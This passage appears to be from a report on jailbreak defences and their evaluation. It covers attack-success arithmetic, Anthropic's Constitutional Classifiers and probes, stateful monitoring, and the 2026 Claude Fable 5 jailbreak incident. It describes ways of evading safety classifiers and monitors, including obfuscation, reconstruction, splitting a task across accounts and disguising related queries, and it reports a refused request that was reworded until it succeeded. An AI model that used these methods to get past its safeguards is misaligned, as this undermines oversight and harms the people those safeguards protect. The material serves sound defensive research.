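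In tests by He and colleagues on two small models, six adaptive attacks each succeeded against RETA less than 10% of the time, averaging 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other. These are among the best results against adaptive attacks for any fine-tuned defence, but they rest on 40 test cases per model. The attacks may also have been weaker than those in the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, which succeeded 71% to 96% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on larger models. He and colleagues report at most 50% against the same three defences, even though one of their six attacks used the same search settings as the 2025 study.

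RETA's check depends on the user being honest. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so sticking closely to the user's request doesn't protect the agent, and the model needs some other rule to reason from.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A detector that catches 95% of attacks sounds strong. Suppose that a jailbreak works on the undefended model half the time. With the detector in front, the chance that one attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. If the attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

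1 − (1 − 0.025)ⁿ.

The chance that at least one attempt gets past the detector exceeds 50% at the 28th attempt and reaches about 92% by the 100th. The table shows how much better the detector has to be to withstand a persistent attacker.

| Share of attacks the detector catches | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5% | 22.4% | 92.0% |
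| 99% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Real attempts are not independent. If a detector always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending a blocked text a hundred times does not help. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured the effect of letting an attacker retry. They tested defences on two small open models, first with one fixed prompt for each of 300 HarmBench requests, then with an attacking language model that had up to ten attempts at each request. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The self-reminder is a note about declining harmful requests, placed after the user's message. The layered defence combines that note with Spotlighting and has the model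 review its own reply in a fresh context. False positives are refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Defence | One fixed prompt | Up to ten attempts | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

If each of ten attempts independently had a 9.7% chance of getting past the layered defence, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. The attacker here succeeded less often than that.

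Most of the increase came from retrying rather than learning. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the model's replies succeeded on 70 without a defence and on 41 with the layered one. A company could therefore benefit from limiting retries as well as improving its detector. If the company in the earlier example closes an account after three flagged messages, the attacker's chance of succeeding before then is 1 − (0.95/0.975)³, or about 7.5% per account. Closing accounts works only if new ones are hard to get, and it does little against prompt injection, where the attacker may not have an account.

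### How defence papers tested in 2026

Repeated and adaptive attacks became more common in defence papers during 2026, but the quality of the tests varies a great deal.

He et al., for instance, retested seven existing defences of the same four types before proposing their own. On Qwen3-4B, the strongest attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they were adaptive. The increase on Llama-3.1-8B was 11.5 percentage points. Part of the increase may come from the choice of cases, since the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had picked as vulnerable.

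Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, designed an attack against their own detector, as Nasr and colleagues had urged. The detector, MTK, tracks a prompt through the layers of a model and checks at each layer how close it is to known harmless prompts. A jailbreak tends to look harmful in some layers and harmless in others. The researchers adapted GCG to make a prompt look harmless to the detector being tested. Against four earlier detectors, the attack both jailbroke the model and escaped detection an average of 60% of the time on Llama-2-7B and 88% on Vicuna-7B. Against MTK, it did both 17% and 13% of the time, respectively.

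Both models date from 2023, and every adaptive attack was a version of GCG, which relies on gradients. MTK uses rankings, which have no useful gradient, so the attack had to optimise an approximation of what the detector measures. An attacker who rewrites text and checks the detector's verdict needs no gradient and might do better, but Zhang and colleagues did not report testing this.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the old pattern. It describes a system that collects new jailbreaks from the web and from its own mistakes, and reports that the system detected 93.9% of attacks on one model. The three models it protected (ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5) are old and weakly defended, and most of the attacks were well known. The system caught 100% of several attacks based on fixed templates but only 70% to 77% of those from PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after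 each refusal. The adaptive tests covered two simple methods, adding a suffix meant to confuse the detector and replacing words with synonyms. Neither defeated the system, but a search like that of Nasr and colleagues would be a much harder test.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and called for researchers to fix the number of attack attempts before testing begins. Otherwise, researchers can stop at whatever number makes the defence look good.

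### Combining defences

Luo and Han tested combinations of 15 defences. Their most secure combination had two filters on the user's message, a safety reminder in the prompt and three filters on the conversation and reply. It reduced the success of five existing attacks by an average of 97.4%, lowered the usefulness of ordinary answers by 9.2% and added about two seconds to each reply. On the newer GPT-5.4-mini it stopped every attack, but it also blocked 7.6% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while the model alone blocked none of them.

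Luo and Han acknowledge that they chose the attacks for their success on undefended models, so none was designed to get past the filters. All the attacks were also single-turn. The 97.4% is therefore a static result, much like those first reported for the twelve defences.

Their figures also suggest that output filters tend to miss the same attacks. Four filters reduced attack success by 67.0%, 70.8%, 15.8% and 67.2% when used separately. If they had missed attacks independently, about 2.7% of the original successes would have remained with all four in place, but 12.4% did. This is a rough check, because the percentages are averages over several attacks. Nasr and colleagues likewise found that their attacks still worked against several detectors combined.

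How a defence's parts are combined also affects how well it works. Bayoumi and colleagues first used a classifier to decide which prompts needed extra protection, so that honest users would be spared its drawbacks. The classifier judged 116 of the 300 harmful requests safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The final version applies the protection to every request, which is why it has more false positives.

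*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining defences that work on different principles, including some that use evidence the attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. The most promising results against adaptive attackers come from defences that take some decisions away from the model. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended setups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An ordinary program that checked replies before users saw them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

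This suits a secret the developer can write down, such as the dishes on the restaurant's secret menu. No such list exists for dangerous chemistry, so a filter has to judge meaning and can make the same kinds of mistakes as a model.

A program outside the model can restrict which actions an agent can take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against one such defence and adaptive attacks 2.6%, although from only three runs. Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside material. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so their attacks would have failed by design in most of the scenarios. But such an agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads, such as following the instructions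 in an email.

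## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic guards its chatbots with *Constitutional Classifiers*, which are much larger than the detectors Nasr and colleagues broke. It has published detailed accounts of how it builds and tests them. The classifiers cover only information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is just part of what Claude refuses.

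In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks rather than every harmful answer. They reasoned that a person without scientific training would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. If making a weapon took ten steps, and an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a usable answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They use a similar model and call it illustrative. A real attacker could retry a failed step or find the answer elsewhere.

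### Written rules and synthetic examples

The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The company turns the list into classifiers in three steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, with harmful and harmless answers.
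2. Other programs translate and reword these examples or disguise them as known jailbreaks, and a language model invents further attacks.
3. The researchers train classifiers on the results, together with ordinary harmless text from contractors.

The company can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because they train the classifiers to treat most chemistry questions as harmless.

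The first system had two classifiers. The input classifier checked the user's prompt, and had also learned to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier checked the reply while the model was still writing it. After each token, it estimated the probability that the complete reply would turn out to be harmful, and the system cut the reply off at the first token t for which

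p(harmful | r₁, …, rₜ) > T,

where r₁ to rₜ are the tokens so far and T is a threshold. This design works even when a chat service shows replies as the model writes them, although a user may see the beginning of a harmful reply before it stops.

### The prototype, the cheaper version and the public challenge

Three sets of results from early 2025 are easy to confuse, because they concern different classifiers and different tests.

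| | Prototype | Cheaper version | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | All four kinds of weapon | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants | Automatically generated prompts | 339 participants |
| Amount of testing | Over 3,000 hours | 10,000 prompts | About 3,700 hours |
| Outcome | No jailbreak answered all ten questions | 4.4% of prompts succeeded | Four participants passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak |
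| Effect on ordinary use | About 44% of traffic refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals, 23.7% more compute | Not reported |

Participants attacking the prototype could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, although nine contained such answers to more than six. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, for example by producing answers so long that they were bound to contain some of the expected details.

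But the prototype refused 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so the result is hard to apply to a product people would use.

The cheaper version used a smaller model and more examples of harmless content. It reduced the success rate of the generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The test used a fixed set of attacks, though some relied on methods absent from the training data. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. That figure covers only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method for all four kinds of weapon, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

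The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Four participants passed all eight questions, all after the first five days. Anthropic judged one jailbreak to be universal and another to be borderline, because its user had to supply parts of an answer in the prompt. The other two passed every question, but not with a single method that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the 339 people as having already got past the classifiers on the first question, so more than 339 may have tried. The four who finished needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average.

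The challenge favoured the attackers in some ways. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who kept triggering them.

On seven of the eight questions, successful answers contained less of the expected detail than an unguarded model's answers. These answers may understate what the jailbreaks could extract, because participants could move on as soon as they reached the passing score.

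### Repairing the classifiers after deployment

The classifiers that Anthropic deployed in 2025 were smaller than those in the challenge and tuned to block fewer legitimate requests. The company warned in its safeguards report that they might therefore be less robust.

Anthropic added measures to compensate. More powerful classifiers review conversations afterwards, when speed matters less. Researchers can earn up to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and contractors watch public forums and black markets for others. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for access without the classifiers.

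When a new jailbreak appears, Anthropic can have a language model write variations of it and retrain the classifiers on them. In a test on about 16,000 red-teaming prompts, training on variations of the earlier half cut the jailbreak success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new classifier took under an hour, though deployment could take days. Retraining would also block more of scientists' legitimate questions, as false positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

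Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This forecast shows that the company was relying on quick repairs as well as prevention. Anthropic also conceded that the safeguards protect less well where a small amount of guidance would be enough to cause harm.

### Checking the reply together with the conversation

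Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the separate input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls these weaknesses *reconstruction* and *output obfuscation*.

The restaurant's menu illustrates both. In a reconstruction attack, the customer scatters pieces of his question through a long, harmless document and asks the assistant to reassemble them, so the input classifier finds only fragments. In an obfuscation attack, he asks the assistant to call each dish by the name of a planet, so the output classifier finds only a list of planets.

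These disguises can make the model's answers worse. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues are not reassured by this, because the difference between the two lower scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that degrade the answers less.

Their remedy is an *exchange classifier*, which checks the reply together with its prompt. The planets in a reply look harmless unless the classifier also sees the instruction to use them as names for secret dishes. The classifier checks the prompt before the model starts to answer and keeps checking the exchange as the model writes its reply. It used about 50% more compute than the earlier pair.

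### A cheap screen before a costly check

To bring the cost down, Cunningham and colleagues put a small classifier in front of a larger one. The small classifier screens everything, and the larger one checks only what the small one flags. The average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two classifiers and f is the share of traffic that goes on to the second. In their first version, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the large one costs 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43.

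This arrangement, called a *cascade*, also reduces the harm from false positives at the screening stage. A harmless question that the screen flags gets a second check instead of a refusal, so the developer can set the screen to flag anything slightly suspicious.

The second classifier can't catch an attack that the screen doesn't pass on. If the screen passes on 95% of attacks and the second classifier catches 98% of those, the cascade catches 93.1%, less than either stage on its own. Bayoumi and colleagues dropped their preliminary classifier for this reason.

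### Probes on the model's internal activity

The final version replaces the small classifier with a *probe*. As a language model processes each token, it produces thousands of numbers that it uses to compute the next one. A probe takes these numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w·aₜ + b.

Here aₜ is the list of internal numbers at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. A high score means the text looks harmful. Since the model has already computed aₜ, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters.

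Training a probe to work in the middle of a reply raises a difficulty. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If two examples share an opening and only one goes on to become harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on the opening, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word has little effect. They then weight the training penalty at each token in proportion to

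exp(z̄ₜ),

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. A token with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening low even if harm follows, but it pays heavily for a confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the probe did nearly as well as a much larger separate classifier. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers, because the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the separate classifier's than a second separate classifier's were. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

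Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that internal activity is also much harder for an attacker to manipulate than a model's final output. That is plausible for attackers who can't see the activity, but it isn't guaranteed, since the adapted GCG attack on MTK, another detector that uses internal activity, sometimes succeeded.

Other developers have reached similar designs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports probes that outperform language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing 8% of cases to a language model reduced errors further, though the size of the reduction is very uncertain. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a probe wrongly flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. An outside red team had found successful attacks for 77 of 88 kinds of misuse, and the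 probe missed at least one attack for 16 of those 77.

### Tests of the successor

In the production version, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score is a weighted combination of the two, with 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula for the cascade gives a compute figure of about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

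Anthropic tested four systems by offering bounties for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about weapons. An answer passed if it had at least half as much of the expected detail as an unguarded model's answer. A jailbreak was called a *high-risk vulnerability* if it produced passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Cost relative to separate classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks that passed all eight | Traffic refused |
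|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

The much-quoted 40-fold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the separate classifiers. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

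The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long *shadow deployment* on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without acting on it. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original system, but the baseline for that figure is the 0.38-point increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations in the first study. Compared with the separate classifiers in the table, which refused 0.073% of traffic, the drop is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

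Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The claim that they found no universal jailbreak means that none of their jailbreaks answered all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. After 30 hours they did find one high-risk vulnerability, defined as a jailbreak that answers six or seven of the eight. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more loosely, as one that works on a majority of the questions in a domain, and by that definition this one might qualify.

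A single discovery is also weak evidence of how the final system compares with the others. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities, but if discoveries occur at random, there would still have been a 12% chance of finding one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, the expected number is about two, so the test can't show that the final system is more secure than the exchange classifier. Conditions also changed between tests, including the rewards, the protected models and four of the eight questions.

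The third system, the cascade without a probe, also had universal jailbreaks that the bounty did not uncover. Experts working outside the bounty found them using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Which generation the February 2026 attack tested

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had got past classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack cost a few hundred dollars for each company's classifiers and used hundreds of thousands of queries, sent from accounts exempt from bans.

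Judging by the dates, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) probably did not attack Anthropic's final system in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. They specify their target as the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 as of 27 November 2025, four days before the shadow deployment of the system with a probe began. They do not say which of the earlier designs was in use, so their result and the 1,736 hours of red-teaming can't be assumed to concern the same defence.

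The newer system may still be vulnerable to such attacks. Davies and colleagues argue that any defence that checks one interaction at a time will struggle to stop them, and a probe still works that way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed countermeasures since, but the institute mainly recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions. Ordinary accounts that set off so many warnings would probably be banned.

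### Monitoring across queries and accounts

An ordinary classifier uses only the current query, while a *stateful* one also uses a record of earlier queries. The simplest record is a count of how often each account has triggered the classifier. An attacker can defeat this by opening more accounts, so a stronger monitor has to connect queries from accounts that appear unrelated.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one for cyberattacks that an attacker splits into innocent-looking tasks and spreads over several accounts. It works in four steps:

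1. A standard monitor scores each conversation for suspicion.
2. Another model converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The program adds it to the group of earlier conversations with the most similar meaning, or starts a new group.
4. If a conversation scores high enough, or if moderate suspicion builds up across a group, a language model examines the related conversations together.

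The last step uses a lot of compute but rarely runs, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay. The monitor caught the split attacks about 30% earlier than a standard monitor. During two months of red-teaming, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers used variations of the same prompt on different accounts.

The tests used simulated traffic with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, far fewer than a real service would have. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, but did not disappear.

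Their design was not meant for automated searches like the one in February. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it against such searches in November, using 35 harmful requests. Monitoring groups of queries reduced the February attack's success rate from 77% to 0% and PAIR's from 80% to 9%. Both attacks depend on sending many similar queries, and once the monitor blocked a group, the attacker learned nothing more from that group.

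The researchers then adapted the attacks. One version made related queries look unrelated, so they never formed a large enough group. The other misled the model that examined the groups. Both versions succeeded on 97% to 100% of the requests. The first still succeeded at least 89% of the time when the attacker predicted the groupings with a different model from the defender's.

Even without an attack, the share of harmless queries blocked rose from 0.35% with a single-query classifier to 3.5% with group monitoring, because innocent people also ask similar questions and the monitor blocks whole groups. An attacker can exploit this by getting a popular topic blocked for everyone. In one test, 250 hostile queries, about 0.1% of the traffic, raised the false-positive rate by about five percentage points. A company might then have to switch the monitor off.

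These results come from a laboratory system built with general-purpose models, whereas Anthropic uses classifiers trained for the task. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the query got through, without checking whether a chatbot would have given a useful answer.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) describes a difficulty that better classifiers would not remove, in which attackers divide a task among accounts that the provider can't connect. The paper compares two cases with identical visible queries. In one, the queries come from a group that pools the answers, and in the other they come from several people who have never met. A monitor with access only to the queries must treat both cases the same way, so it either misses the group or blocks the unrelated users.

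A provider needs evidence from outside the text, such as payment details or proof of identity, to tell them apart. Sabolić and colleagues gave their monitor no account information, so a company that collects such evidence might do better than their results suggest.

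## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in response to a reported jailbreak. Anthropic took the model offline worldwide for nearly three weeks. The company and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no common scale for judging severity.

### From release to return

Anthropic released two models on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it for defensive cybersecurity. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers that check for help with cyberattacks, much as Anthropic's older classifiers do for weapons.

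Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

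On 26 June, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier.

This sequence comes mainly from Anthropic's published statements, while officials' thinking is known mostly from press reports. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. According to ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in Russia or China, among other countries, might use the models, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had personally alerted the Treasury Secretary.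 Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and one of its cloud hosts.

Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. That is compatible with the press account, since the letter could have named the users of concern without describing the jailbreak.

The accounts differ on two other points. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, refers to jailbreak reports from Amazon and several other companies. CNAS also writes that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's statements mention no earlier request to do so.

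### What the Amazon report showed

The case for the government's order rests on the abilities that the safeguards blocked. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so anyone who bypassed all its safeguards would have those abilities. Within three days of release, a source that the administration called a "highly credible trusted partner" had bypassed some of them. Officials did not yet know how much more the technique could bypass, and a foreign intelligence service could have been using it while they found out.

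There were other signs that the safeguards could fail. According to Fable 5's model card, as cited by CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security group 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. But 0DIN counted 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than these two models, which Anthropic was already selling.

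Anthropic's main argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did not keep these results from anyone. Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

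It added that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models because of them would halt nearly all new releases. The treatment of GPT-5.5 partly supports this argument. CNAS reports that in April the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for that model within six hours, yet the order against Fable 5 was the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. However, GPT-5.5 may have seemed less dangerous, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the stronger model for cyberattacks.

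Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the particular results in the Amazon report, but weaker evidence about what the technique could do. If the test code contains only flaws that Haiku 4.5 can handle, the test can't show whether a jailbroken Fable 5 could do more. A better test would use the technique on software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but neither of its June posts describes such a test.

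The exploit code is also awkward for Anthropic. The company first said only that the model had identified vulnerabilities, and mentioned the exploit in its account on 30 June. In July, it published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, which included exploit development. Anthropic called the Amazon finding a borderline case involving routine defensive work, but at least one of the outputs fell into a category on that list, even if smaller models could have produced it.

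### Katie Moussouris's reading

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the report after Anthropic sent her a copy. She said Anthropic was not paying her. According to her account in The Atlantic, quoted by Willison (2026), the testers gave Fable 5 deliberately insecure code, and it refused to review it for security issues. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it complied, and the testers then did some further steps by hand. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence.

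Her argument is stronger than a claim that the testers meant well, because a programmer can't fix a flaw without finding it, or be sure the repair works without testing for the flaw again. In a post of her own, which Willison also quotes, she writes that defenders go through this cycle every day. She concludes that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

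Still, rewording the request got the model to do much the same work it had earlier refused, which is what "jailbreak" normally means. If Moussouris is right that it should have complied, the mistake was the earlier refusal. Either way, an attacker can ask for a repair as easily as a defender can.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, because they resemble harmful ones. It calls this band of requests the *safety margin*, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives the company a way to sort jailbreaks:

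- A **minor jailbreak** gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, which is unlikely to be harmful.
- A **narrow harmful jailbreak** unlocks one specific harmful behaviour.
- A **universal jailbreak** unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviours.

Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June to be minor.

Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak in its statement on Fable 5 refers only to "a wide range of cyber capabilities", without giving a number. In its earlier bounty tests of the weapons classifiers, Anthropic asked for passing answers to all eight questions. CNAS counts a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. A technique that worked on every kind of cyberattack and nothing else would clearly be universal by Anthropic's definition, but would fall short of the broadest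 level on CNAS's scale, which covers several domains.

The absence of a universal jailbreak is less reassuring for Fable 5, where the concern is cyberattacks, than it would be for a chatbot guarding against questions about nerve agents. Someone building a weapon would need many correct answers, so a jailbreak that yields only one is of limited use, but a single unknown flaw in widely used software can be enough to cause serious harm.

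As Anthropic says, a government that recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak would end up recalling all of them. But a government that acted only on universal jailbreaks could ignore a narrow one that did real damage. The decision to recall a model therefore has to depend on how much harm the jailbreak makes possible, as well as how broadly it works.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained another classifier to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may provide information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

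According to Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 can find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and produce the exploit demonstration, so users may still get such results after the fix. The fix keeps the request away from Fable 5, the stronger model, which might have found something worse. This fits Anthropic's stated aim of blocking only what Fable 5 adds to existing tools.

The 99% figure concerns one technique that Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier. It doesn't measure how often a new technique, or even a reworded version of the old one, would succeed. Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested also had reported attack success rates near zero until the attackers changed their methods. If ten other techniques still worked on Fable 5, an attacker who found the first one blocked could use another. The new classifier may well catch some of the jailbreaks that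 Hall counted, but the published figure doesn't cover them.

Broader tests are more useful for judging a model as a whole. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which the non-profit FAR.AI published in July, ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each reliably. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, experts in the department that restricted the model thought well of its original safeguards. But Anthropic did not publish the test results with this statement, so readers cannot tell what the researchers tried.

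Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which are among the uses the company says it does not want to block. Many users had already complained that the original safeguards were too broad. Anthropic has not said how much the false-positive rate rose, but even a small increase could affect many people. On a service with ten million coding requests a day, for example, an increase of half a percentage point would wrongly block 50,000 more requests each day.

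Moussouris had warned about this trade-off. A classifier can't determine from a request to fix some code whether the person asking owns it. Anthropic says it expects to block requests for higher-risk work, such as authorised attempts to break into a company's systems, until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed what would make a jailbreak serious enough for a government to act. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and proposed four criteria.

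| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a narrow target | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
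| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes specialist knowledge | The technique is already public |

The more detailed July draft turns these into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors add up the four scores to get a level, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The Amazon report would presumably have been rated CJS-0, going by Anthropic's account of it.

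Assessors can raise the calculated level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak produces a single very serious output, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They might also raise it if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak or if an attacker could combine it with another one.

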